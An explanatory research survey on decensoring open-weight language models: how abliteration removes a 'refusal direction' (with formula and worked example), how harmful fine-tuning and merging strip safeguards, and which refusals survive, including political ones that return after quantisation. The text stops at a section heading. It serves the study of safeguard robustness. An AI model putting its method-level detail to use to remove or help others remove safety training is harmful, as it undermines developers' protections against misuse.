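# Which refusals survive the deliberate decensoring of language models, and why

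## Refusal in language models and the ways it is removed

A language model refuses when it declines to do what a user has asked, usually with an apology and a line about harm or policy. Developers train their chat models to refuse requests they consider dangerous, such as help with weapons or fraud. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer controls any later changes to that training. But the developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters (or weights), the billions of numbers that determine what the model computes, and anyone who downloads them can change them.

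Many people use that freedom to make models stop refusing. Any deliberate change with this aim counts as decensoring, and the resulting models circulate under labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". They refuse far less than the originals, but many still refuse some requests, and researchers disagree about why. The disagreement matters in practice because a developer who wants refusals to hold once other people have the weights needs to know where in the model refusal is located.

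### How a model comes to refuse

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous collection of text, adjusting its parameters to improve the predictions. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If someone types in a question, the model may answer it or may produce more questions, because a page that opens with a question is often a quiz.

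Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin with instruction tuning, in which they train the model on sample conversations that show the behaviour they want, including refusals. Then they collect human judgements about which of several replies is best. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these judgements to train a separate reward model that scores replies, and they adjust the language model to earn higher scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the judgements, as Sokhansanj (2025) explains in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a survey of decensored models.

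An open-weight model's refusals come from the same parameters as its grammar and arithmetic, not from a separate filter or a list of forbidden words. A company that runs a chatbot may also put filters around the model, but these aren't included when someone downloads the weights. Removing the model's own refusals therefore means changing its parameters without damaging its other abilities. Part of the dispute is whether post-training creates refusal from nothing or builds on something already present from pretraining.

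### The refusal direction

The models discussed here are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. For every token in a conversation, a transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. At first the vector represents only the token itself. Each layer reads the vector and adds to it. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network processes the result. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. Because layers add to the residual stream rather than replace it, whatever an early layer writes there stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

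Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions in the space of such vectors. The further the residual stream reaches along a direction for French, say, the more the model treats the text as French. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this idea to refusal. They took a model's average internal state on harmful requests and its average state on harmless ones, and subtracted:

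r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless), scaled to length 1

This r is the refusal direction. To remove it from an internal state h, one subtracts whatever part of h lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·r) r

The term h·r is the dot product, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. It measures how far h extends along r. Multiplying r by this number gives the part of h that lies in the refusal direction, and subtracting that part leaves the rest of h unchanged.

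As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model's residual stream has only three entries (real ones have thousands), and its average state is (4, 1, 3) on harmful requests and (1, 1, −1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 0, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the refusal direction r = (0.6, 0, 0.8). If a new harmful request produces the state h = (5, 2, 5), the dot product of h with r is 5 × 0.6 + 2 × 0 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. Removal subtracts 7r = (4.2, 0, 5.6) and leaves h′ = (0.8, 2, −0.6). The dot product of h′ with r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so nothing remains in the refusal direction. The middle entry is still 2 because the middle entry of r is 0. A harmless state such as (1, 3, −1) has a dot product of only −0.2 with r, so removal barely changes it, to (1.12, 3, −0.84).

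The same subtraction turns both averages into (1.12, 1, −0.84). This would happen with any numbers, because the averages differ only along r, so removing their components along r makes them equal, at least in the layer they came from. Individual requests may still differ. If some harmful requests also differ from harmless ones in the middle entry, the edit leaves that difference in place, and later layers can still use it.

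One can do the subtraction while the model runs, or alter the weights once so that the model never writes anything along r. Arditi and colleagues showed that the two are mathematically equivalent, but altering the weights produces an ordinary model file that its maker can upload and others can share. Hobbyists adopted the method under the name abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration", as *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on terrorist misuse of AI, explains.

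### What removing the direction did

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Developers had aligned the Gemma and Llama models with preference training and the Qwen and Yi models with fine-tuning, so the finding does not depend on one post-training method.

The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. After the researchers removed the refusal direction, the models refused far less often and gave unsafe replies instead. When the researchers added the difference between the averages to a model's internal state, it began to refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model declined to discuss the physical benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.

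The two results together are much stronger evidence than either alone. Deleting a direction might suppress refusal merely by damaging something refusal needs, but that would not easily explain the yoga reply. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal in these models. However, they computed many candidate directions in each model and kept the one that best switched refusal off and on with little other change. This search shows that one very effective direction exists, but not that it is the only one.

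The edit seemed to do little damage to the models' other abilities. On general tests of knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics, the largest edited model of each family scored within 1.5 percentage points of its original. Scores dropped consistently only on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, where those models lost 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues thought this made sense because some of its questions, such as those on conspiracy theories and stereotypes, are similar to ones that models refuse.

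Later work suggests that the edit has side effects. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) gave original and abliterated versions of two models a decision task that the originals never refused in 10,800 decisions. The abliterated versions still decided differently. The edit made the Gemma model less confident in its decisions and the Qwen model more confident. Standard benchmarks would miss this change, which suggests that r carries more than refusal.

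Arditi and colleagues' results also included an early sign that refusal might not vanish completely. They gave edited models 159 requests from HarmBench, a second public test set, and used a classifier to judge whether each reply got past refusal. Edited Qwen models did so on 78% to 84% of the requests. For Llama-2 models, the result depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. With Meta's default prompt, the edited 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions got past refusal on 23%, 7% and 4% of the requests. Without it, they did so on 80%, 61% and 63%. The default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, though further analysis suggested that its wording alone did not explain the gap.

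A model that had lost its refusal direction could still refuse most of the time if it was instructed to be careful. Even without such instructions, the Llama-2 models failed to answer between a fifth and two-fifths of the requests successfully. Some of these failures may be bad answers rather than refusals. Arditi and colleagues described their work as an existence proof and left open what the direction represents. It could be "harm" or "danger", or it could have no simple meaning.

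### Fine-tuning and other routes

People knew how to remove refusal before anyone had isolated a direction for it. Harmful fine-tuning means training a finished chat model further on examples of compliance with harmful requests. It uses the same methods as post-training and needs little data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites one experiment that removed a model's safeguards with 100 malicious examples and another that removed GPT-4's with 340. The model largely keeps its useful abilities, according to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that ordinary, benign datasets also weaken refusals, though less.

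GPT-4 is not open-weight, so the problem also affects companies that let customers fine-tune models on company servers. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for testing defences, points out that the provider does not repeat its expensive preference training after a customer's fine-tuning, and so implicitly assumes that refusals will survive it.

Refusals that survive abliteration are easier to interpret than those that survive harmful fine-tuning. Abliteration requires only requests, without example answers, and deletes one component that the editor can specify. If the model still refuses a request afterwards, the refusal did not depend on that component alone. Fine-tuning requires examples of compliant answers and may change anything in the model that helps to reproduce them. A refusal that persists after fine-tuning may only mean that the training was too short or did not cover the subject.

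Some decensorers train models on conversations from which they have filtered out every refusal. Others merge models, blending the parameters of a decensored model with those of another. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes merging as a way to add abilities such as reasoning. Some newer methods go beyond removing a single direction. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compares methods that remove one direction, or in one case several, with a method that instead adjusts parts of the model to move its internal outputs on harmful requests towards those on harmless ones. Makers also combine these techniques. Among the models that Sokhansanj tested, some of the most compliant had been abliterated and then fine-tuned further, and the most compliant of all was a merge.

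### How many decensored models there are

Most of this activity is visible on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. In May 2026, Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report, put the number of abliterated models there at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July, which also includes models tagged "uncensored" and "heretic". In September, NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, reported more than 5,000 abliterated models. The three 2026 figures rest on different labels and perhaps different searches, so they don't show that the number rose and then fell.

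They also reflect the number of files more than the number of times someone decensored a model. 10a Labs, a security research firm, counted the two separately for January 2024 to early March 2026. It found 3,471 original decensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, which other users had repackaged to run on ordinary computers. Copies made up about two-thirds of everything it found. People published about 89 new originals a month before November 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after the release of Heretic, a free program that automates abliteration. These figures depend on a language model's sorting of the repositories, which 10a Labs did not check against human labels.

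Two earlier surveys counted more broadly. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for telltale words and by September 2025 had collected 8,608 repositories, including copies, from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, traced how models derive from one another and counted 11,598 uncensored models. Their count includes models that never had safeguards to remove, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model with over 19 million downloads. The most useful of these figures for deliberate removals is the 10a Labs count of originals, which had reached a few thousand by early 2026 and was growing by several hundred a month.

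### The refusals that remain

Sokhansanj found that the average decensored model refused or otherwise failed to comply with about one in five requests, although an NPR headline described these models as never saying no.

Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests each to 20 decensored models, chosen to cover the main families and sizes, and to five unmodified models for comparison. Most of the requests used no trick wording, because a decensored model should not need it to comply. A reply counted as compliant if it met the request fully or in part. On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests and the decensored ones with 80.0% (74.1% in an earlier preprint of the study). Compliance varied a good deal among the decensored models, with a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points. Size made no systematic difference, and one model of about 14 billion parameters ranked sixth,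 ahead of many larger ones.

The 19.2% baseline does not mean that safety training fails on a fifth of seriously dangerous requests. One of the five unmodified models, a DeepSeek derivative, complied with 39% of the requests and raised the average. The test also included material that regulations in China or the European Union restrict, and unmodified models answered some of those requests quite readily.

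Sokhansanj counted the remaining 20% of the decensored models' replies as non-compliant, including errors (0.6% of all replies) and nonsense (2.6%). That leaves about 17%, or one reply in six, in which a model altered to make it comply gave a coherent reply but still did not comply.

Other tests have found fewer remaining refusals, and sometimes none. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that two models without their safety training complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. Stokel-Walker quotes the maker of an abliterated version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, as saying that it still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. When Anthropic removed the restrictions from GLM-5.3 in its own research, the model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. The two results come from different edits and different requests, applied to the same underlying model.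 Because the refusal rate depends on the edit and the requests as well as the model, it makes little sense to quote it as a fixed property of the model.

The usual measure is residual refusal, the share of harmful requests that a decensored model still refuses. Young calculates it on held-out requests, which were not used to make the edit. This is a sensible precaution, since an edit tends to look more thorough on the requests it was fitted to than on others. Residual refusal does not cover every failure to comply, because a model may also garble its answer or deflect by changing the subject or softening the request. Sokhansanj's 20% is therefore a ceiling on residual refusal for those models and requests.

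Researchers rarely read thousands of replies themselves to decide which are refusals. They may search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", which is quick but agrees poorly with human readers. They may also use a judge, a second model that labels each reply. Arditi and colleagues used a list of phrases to detect refusals and a judge to detect harmful content.

Judge models vary widely in accuracy. Sokhansanj labelled 300 replies by hand and compared five candidate judges against those labels. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels on whether a reply was compliant in 99.7% of cases, and Llama 3.3 70B in 68.3%. An error rate of nearly a third would have obscured the one-in-six remainder that the study was trying to measure, so the choice of GPT-5 mattered. Its score may be slightly inflated, because the same person devised the categories and supplied all the labels.

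Researchers have proposed three explanations for the refusals that survive. The first is that fine-tuning adds refusal only superficially to a model that would otherwise comply, and the surviving refusals are the ones the removal happened to miss. The second is that refusal is spread over many internal directions and layers, some of which keep working after an edit removes the most prominent ones. The third is that refusal comes from the pretraining data, so part of it was in the model before post-training began.

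## Which requests are still refused after decensoring

Decensoring removes some kinds of refusal more than others. One large abliterated model refused none of the test requests about cybercrime but still refused most of those about violence. Some surviving refusals have nothing to do with harm, as when a model declines to reveal its own instructions. A model that has stopped refusing may also dodge the question or repeat a government's official position instead of answering.

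### Violence, sexual content and hate

Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) give the most detailed breakdown by subject in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* They abliterated GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model with about 320 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the largest model Arditi and colleagues tested. The original model refused 92% to 100% of the requests in six public sets of harmful requests, but only 51% in a seventh, where many questions are merely sensitive. After the edit, the model refused between 8% and 48%, depending on the set. Of the 799 requests with a usable verdict for both versions, the original refused 546 that the edited model did not, and the edited model refused only two that the original did not.

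Most of the spread from 8% to 48% seems to come from what the requests are about. The sets with the lowest rates consist largely of requests for illegal procedures, and those with the highest concentrate on violence, sexual content and self-harm. One of the latter, StrongREJECT, sorts its requests into six categories. The original model refused at least 96% of the requests in every category, so the differences appeared only after the edit:

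| StrongREJECT category | Requests | Still refused | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 26 | 62% | 43–78% |
| Sexual content | 22 | 50% | 31–69% |
| Hate, harassment and discrimination | 25 | 48% | 30–67% |
| Disinformation and deception | 21 | 38% | 21–59% |
| Nonviolent crimes | 29 | 21% | 10–38% |
| Illegal goods and services | 27 | 15% | 6–32% |

The top three categories contain about half the requests but more than two-thirds of the surviving refusals (39 of 57). The intervals are too wide to rank those three, but violence is clearly above illegal goods.

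Results were similar on HarmBench, which uses different categories. The edited model refused 27% of harassment requests, 7% of misinformation requests and none of the 31 cybercrime requests. It refused only three of 19 requests about chemical and biological harm, so the surviving refusals do not seem to concentrate on the gravest dangers. Categories with similar names are not always comparable. The model refused eight of StrongREJECT's 21 disinformation requests but only two of HarmBench's 29 misinformation requests, although the same judge labelled both sets of replies.

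To test whether the edit worked merely by disturbing the model, Shi and colleagues removed a random direction at a right angle to the refusal direction. The model still refused 98.7% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 99.3% with no edit. When they removed the refusal direction in the same way, it refused 32%. The drop therefore depends on which direction is removed, though they tried only one random direction, and several would make a better control.

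Technical faults in the edit don't explain most of the surviving refusals. The 32% refusal rate comes from a temporary version of the edit that didn't miss any part of the network and had no rounding errors. The saved model refused 38% of the same test set, and rounding may explain those few extra points, since saving the model in a compressed format could have restored some of what the edit removed.

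A better objection is that Shi and colleagues found the direction using largely requests for illegal procedures, the same kind for which the edit removed refusals most thoroughly. Refusals about violence or sex might depend on other directions that such a sample does not reveal. To test this, the researchers fitted new edits to violence, sexual content and hate alone, removing between one and 12 directions, and tried each edit on 73 other requests from those categories. The unedited model refused 99% of them, while the edited versions refused between 20% and 47%.

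The tailored edits removed most of the refusals in these categories, but none removed all of them. Removing more directions did not steadily reduce refusals: removing one left 38%, three left 23%, five left 47% and eight left 20%. The researchers fitted each version separately, using a partly random process, so much of this variation may be noise. The 20% figure also understates refusals, because with eight directions removed, 16% of replies ran out of space before they reached an answer, and unfinished replies do not count as refusals.

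These results rule out the simple explanation that refusals about violence, sex and hate share one extra direction that is easy to find. The remaining refusals may still be removable, since none appeared when Anthropic tested its own edit of the related GLM-5.3.

The study also covers only one model, with between 13 and 43 requests in each category, and no person checked the judge's labels. Repeating the test could shift a rate by one to three percentage points, but the choice of judge matters more. On SimpleSafetyTests, a small set of severe requests, the judge labelled 48% of replies as refusals, while matching replies against a list of stock phrases gave 34%. The phrase list misses replies to requests about self-harm that express worry and urge the person to seek help without saying "I cannot". Shi and colleagues work in the research programme of OrcaRouter, the company that published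 the edited model. If anything, this gives them a reason to present the edit as thorough, which makes their report that many refusals remain somewhat more credible.

### Whether the ranking holds in other models

Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, partially abliterated 24 models and found a different order. Refusals fell most for misinformation (22.3 percentage points on average) and least for copyright (8.2 points).

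The two rankings are hard to compare. Hadetskyi and colleagues, who work at a security company, wanted a model that would help with authorised hacking but still refuse other requests, so they aimed their edit at cybersecurity and left much of each model unchanged. They detected refusals with a list of phrases, which would miss the gentle refusals that Shi and colleagues' judge caught. They also ranked subjects by how far refusal fell, whereas Shi and colleagues ranked them by how much refusal remained.

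The last difference alone can change the order. In Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, copyright refusals fell from 50% to 40% and refusals about illegal activities from 91% to 85%. Copyright refusals fell more, both in percentage points and as a share of the original rate (a fifth against about a fifteenth). After the edit, the model still refused far fewer copyright requests because it had refused only half of them to begin with. A subject can therefore look resistant when subjects are ranked by how far refusals fell, merely because the model rarely refused those requests before the edit.

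The studies partly agree. About half of the requests behind the 24-model averages came from HarmBench, and refusals fell most for misinformation and cybercrime. Those were also the two HarmBench categories in which GLM-5.3-Flash had the fewest refusals left. The agreement on cybercrime is weaker evidence because Hadetskyi and colleagues were targeting that category.

Kimi K2 was tested on another set of requests, which the researchers wrote themselves. An edit aimed at cybersecurity cut its refusals on that subject from 100% to 7%. The edited model still refused 100% of requests for explicit content, 88% for misinformation, 75% for violence, 56% for illegal goods and 44% for violations of privacy. Refusals of explicit content and violence survived more often than refusals of illegal goods, as they did in GLM-5.3-Flash. But there were only 16 requests for explicit content, and there was no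 particular reason to expect a cybersecurity edit to affect them. Misinformation was still mostly refused on this set, although it was the easiest subject to free across the 24 models.

Another measurement by Hadetskyi and colleagues makes a general ranking less likely. They computed a separate refusal direction for each subject in five models and compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at a right angle. The average cosine between violence and illegal goods was 0.94, so removing their nearly identical directions should reduce refusals about equally for both. In GLM-5.3-Flash, however, 62% of refusals remained for violence and 15% for illegal goods. Either that model differs from the other five, or something besides the direction preserves refusals about violence.

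The models also differed from one another far more than the subjects did. The largest fall in refusal was 38.9 points for Qwen3-8B but only 1.4 for Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the same family. Mistral-Large did not change. Some models refused copyright requests more often after the edit. Averages across these models are therefore a poor guide to any one of them, and so far no complete ranking of subjects has held across models. The evidence supports the narrower claim that refusals of explicit and violent content outlasted refusals concerning illegal goods in two very large models after two different edits.

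### Refusals about the model itself

Chat models also refuse harmless requests, such as questions about their hidden instructions. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) tested whether these refusals depend on the same mechanism as refusals of harmful requests. They used a second network to break the internal state of Google's Gemma-2-9B into thousands of "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognisable subject such as illegal drugs. One group of features was more active on harmful requests than on ordinary questions, and another was more active on questions about the model itself. They then suppressed each group while the model ran.

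Before any features were suppressed, the model refused every harmful request and every question about itself, as measured by matching its responses against a list of phrases. Suppressing the harm features cut refusals of harmful requests to 55% but left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Suppressing the self-reference features cut refusals of questions about the model to 35% and refusals of harmful requests to 95%. Suppressing random features changed neither rate.

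The fall from 100% to 35% looks like a successful removal, but most of it was a change of wording. Khindkar and Povarova also had a judge sort the replies into open refusals, deflections and neither:

| Replies to questions about the model | Open refusal | Deflection | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before suppression | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| After suppressing self-reference features | 40% | 50% | 10% |

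After the intervention, the model still refused or deflected nine times out of ten, but it used fewer of the phrases on the list. Its compliance, scored separately from 0 to 5, rose by 0.20 points, too little to distinguish from no change. The change was more substantive for harmful requests, where a quarter of the replies became neither refusals nor deflections and compliance rose by 0.85 points.

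In another experiment, Khindkar and Povarova added the harm direction to the model's internal state while it answered questions about itself. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but it began to cite danger as the reason. For example, when asked about its instructions, it replied that sharing them could harm others. Words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size produced at most 2.2. The reason a model gives for refusing is therefore weak evidence of what caused the refusal.

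This suggests that ordinary abliteration would miss many refusals of this sort. In Gemma-2-9B, the usual refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.24 with the direction for questions about the model. But the evidence is thin, because Khindkar and Povarova had only about 20 test requests of each type and intervened temporarily in an ordinary chat model instead of testing a decensored release.

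In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) compared two open-weight models with abliterated versions that other people had published. One was Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, from the American chipmaker Nvidia. When asked in Chinese whether it supported independence for Taiwan, the original model usually gave a one-sentence reply: "I am a language model trained by NVIDIA researchers." The abliterated version gave the same reply just as often, in four of six answers. Ko argues that a sentence naming Nvidia most likely comes from the company's own post-training data, and that it behaves like a learned template rather than a refusal. If so, post-training can teach a model a way of not answering that has little to do with the refusal direction.

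### Political refusals that return after compression

Chinese law requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and many Chinese models refuse questions about subjects such as the 1989 killing of protesters in Beijing. People with no interest in weapons or fraud may still want to remove these refusals, and a company made the best-known attempt to do so.

In early 2025, the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and released the result as R1-1776. China Media Project (2025), a research group that follows Chinese media, reports that the training data covered about 300 topics known to be censored. According to the model's page, *R1 1776*, Perplexity then tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human annotators and judge models, to check that it remained fully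 "uncensored".

A fixed test can only find refusals on subjects its makers thought of. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, instead used a method that searches for refused subjects. It prompts a model to list subjects it avoids, uses those to find more, and then checks separately whether the model refuses requests about each one. On a model whose safety training data is public, the method found about five-sixths of the subjects the model had learned to refuse.

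Rager and colleagues applied it to the 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776, whose weights they had compressed to eight bits. The model refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, including Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang, human rights, the Chinese political system and the pandemic. It also refused incomplete requests, as did every other model in that comparison. With uncompressed 16-bit weights, the same model refused none of the ten political groups.

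Perplexity's own service for developers showed similar censorship. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the service ran the compressed version, although the company had evaluated the uncompressed one during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

Quantisation compresses a model by rounding each weight to the nearest of a limited set of values, so that it can be stored with fewer bits. Contributors to a forum thread, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, suggested two reasons this might bring refusals back. The new behaviour may have been so delicate that rounding errors broke it, or retraining may have moved the weights by less than a rounding step, so that rounding moved them back.

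Suppose, with invented numbers, that compression rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1. If retraining moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, both values round to 0.5 and the change disappears. If it moves another weight from 0.53 to 0.56, the old value rounds to 0.5 and the new one to 0.6, so the change grows from 0.03 to 0.1. When weights are spread evenly between the steps, a shift of 0.03 changes the rounded value of three in ten, and the rest round to the same value as before retraining. The compressed model is then mostly the compressed original with some exaggerated changes, so both explanations could be partly right.

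The replies suggest that the old behaviour came back. When the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 refuses, it nearly always leaves its reasoning section empty and goes straight to a stock apology. The compressed R1-1776 does the same in the example that Rager and colleagues print, with an almost identical apology. Random damage would be more likely to produce errors or confusion than such a close copy of the original refusal.

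Similar reversals happen in models unrelated to political censorship. In unlearning, developers train a model to forget particular material, such as copyrighted books. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) describes a model that kept only 13% of the targeted knowledge after unlearning but about 89% once the researchers compressed it. They attribute this to the old and new weights being so close that they tend to round to the same values. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) proposes a training method to reduce the problem. When refusals return after compression, the retraining probably changed the weights only slightly, and their return need not mean that political refusal is especially hard to remove.

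Compression can weaken abliteration too, though the results vary. In a small check on GLM-5.3-Flash, Shi and colleagues found that 3% of refusals remained when they applied the edit without rounding, 19% when they first saved it in the model's 8-bit format, and 9% after they reduced the rounding error. But Ko found no refusals in an abliterated Qwen model with most of its weights compressed to about two bits. The model's makers had stored many of the edited parts at higher precision than before, which may have protected the edit.

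Most of the decensored models on Hugging Face are compressed copies, so anyone measuring leftover refusal needs to test the file that people run.

### Political answers after the refusals have gone

In Ko's tests, the original Qwen refused 23 of 27 requests about the events of 1989 and gave the official account in the other four. None of its 27 replies said that the army had fired on civilians. The abliterated version refused none of the requests and was also much better at telling true statements from false ones. The original was about equally likely to affirm that the army fired on civilians as to deny it, while the abliterated version clearly favoured the true statement. Removing refusal had given access to information that the model already contained.

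The edit moved the model's answers on Taiwan away from Beijing's position, but they still broadly favored it. When Ko asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, the abliterated Qwen's probability of answering yes was 77% in Traditional Chinese characters, 98% in Simplified characters and 80% in English. The phrase "an inalienable part of China", or a close equivalent, appeared in 115 of its 243 open answers, down from 166 in the original. It also still used official Chinese names for the events of 1989 as if they were neutral terms.

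None of these replies is a refusal, so a count of refusals would give the model a perfect score. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes the same problem with other Chinese models, which often evade political questions by changing the subject, leaving out information or giving the state's version of events. Searching for stock refusal phrases misses all of these evasions.

The script a question is written in can affect the answer more than abliteration does. Taiwan uses Traditional characters and mainland China uses Simplified ones, and Ko converted the same sentences from one script to the other. Nvidia's unedited model affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic with a probability of 91% in Simplified characters and 6% in Traditional ones. Across Ko's full set of statements about sovereignty, abliteration hardly changed the gap between the scripts. Statements about Japan, New Zealand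 and South Korea showed almost no gap, so the model was not simply worse at reading Simplified characters.

Training text is a plausible source of this pattern. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, Ko found that passages about Taiwan in Simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as passages in Traditional characters. Fortune (2026) describes a paper in *Nature* that examines how Chinese state media enters training data, partly through CulturaX, a large open collection. A model could absorb a political position from such text without being trained to refuse, in which case removing its refusals would not remove the position. Neither source traces a particular answer to particular documents, and developers may also teach political positions during post-training.

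Ko has a stake in the subject as a member of Taiwan's legislature, and scored the answers against the constitution of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name. No independent human coders have checked the open answers yet. The yes-or-no probabilities depend less on Ko's judgement, and readers can compare each original model with its abliterated version without sharing Ko's view of Taiwan's status.

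R1-1776 showed a similar split between languages in an early test. China Media Project found that the model's answers on China were more nuanced in English, but that its Chinese answers were "largely unaltered", including a statement that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. The test was in March 2025, before Perplexity's fix, so compression may have played a part. But compression would not easily explain why only the English answers improved, since Rager and colleagues saw it restore censorship in both languages. China Media Project gave examples instead of counts, so the size of the difference is unknown.

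### How strong the evidence is for each kind

| What remains | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals about violence, sexual content and hate | Shi and colleagues: 48–62% left in GLM-5.3-Flash, and 20–47% after edits fitted to these subjects. Hadetskyi and colleagues: explicit and violent content also held up in Kimi K2 | Good for GLM-5.3-Flash, weak as a general ranking |
| Refusals about the model itself | Khindkar and Povarova: still 100% after suppression of harm features in Gemma-2-9B | Suggestive; about 20 requests and a temporary intervention |
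| Deflections in place of open refusals | Khindkar and Povarova: deflections rose from 35% to 50%. Ko: a stock reply survived abliteration in an Nvidia model | Weak on how common they are, but enough to show that phrase counts can mislead |
| Political refusals that return after compression | Rager and colleagues: ten groups of topics refused at 8 bits and none at 16 bits in R1-1776 | Strong for this model; the cause is probable but untested |
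| Official political positions without refusal | Ko: an abliterated Qwen refused nothing about 1989 but still affirmed Beijing's claim to Taiwan | Fairly good for the Qwen model; the source of the positions is uncertain |

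## The view that refusal is a thin layer added by fine-tuning

The simplest of the three explanations is that the base model has learned enough from its training text to answer almost any request, including harmful ones, and has no tendency to refuse. Post-training adds that tendency by changing how the model begins its replies to certain requests, and leaves the rest of the model mostly unchanged. On this view, if a decensored model still refuses one request in six, the decensoring was too brief or too narrow to affect those requests, and more thorough decensoring would remove those refusals too.

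### A few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave this view its usual form in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They call safety training shallow if it changes a model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of a reply, just enough to start a refusal. They relate this to the "superficial alignment hypothesis" of Zhou and colleagues, which holds that a model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining and that post-training mostly teaches it a style of answering.

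Their argument starts from the observation that refusals usually open with the same few words. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma chat model of similar size began 96.7% with "I am unable".

Qi and colleagues then tried such openings on the base versions of the two models. With no opening supplied, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. In ordinary text, people who begin by apologising seldom then do what was asked, and the base models had learned this pattern in pretraining. Post-training can therefore make a model look safe just by making it likely to open with an apology.

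To see whether developers' training really takes this short cut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model, token by token, as both read the same harmful answers. They measured the gap between the two sets of predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)]

P(t) is the probability that the chat model gives to token t, Q(t) is the base model's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero when the models agree. As an invented example, suppose a model can only refuse or comply. At the start of a reply, the chat model gives refusing a probability of 96% and the base model gives it 5%, so D is about 2.7. Ten tokens into a harmful answer, the chat model gives refusing 50% and the base model 45%, so D is about 0.005. Qi and colleagues found that D was much larger over the first few tokens than later on in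 both pairs of models.

They also explain why training would affect little beyond the opening words. People who write sample conversations don't write replies that start to help with a crime and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only replies generated by the model being trained. Once that model nearly always opens with a refusal, it produces hardly any harmful replies to penalize. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to how language models generate each token from the ones before it, and suggests that this creates weaknesses beyond the opening words.

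The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening times the probability of the rest, given that opening. If both are 0.9, the product is 0.81. Training that cuts the first to 0.001 lowers the product to 0.0009 but leaves the second at 0.9, so if someone supplies the opening, the model still completes the answer with probability 0.9.

Llama-2-7B-Chat roughly fits this view. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. The rate rose to 56.1% with 20 tokens but only to 57.0% with 40, levelling off well short of 100%. Some of the other replies may have been poor answers rather than refusals, but the levelling-off is a first hint that the model's tendency to refuse is not limited entirely to the opening of its reply.

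### What a thin layer predicts about removal

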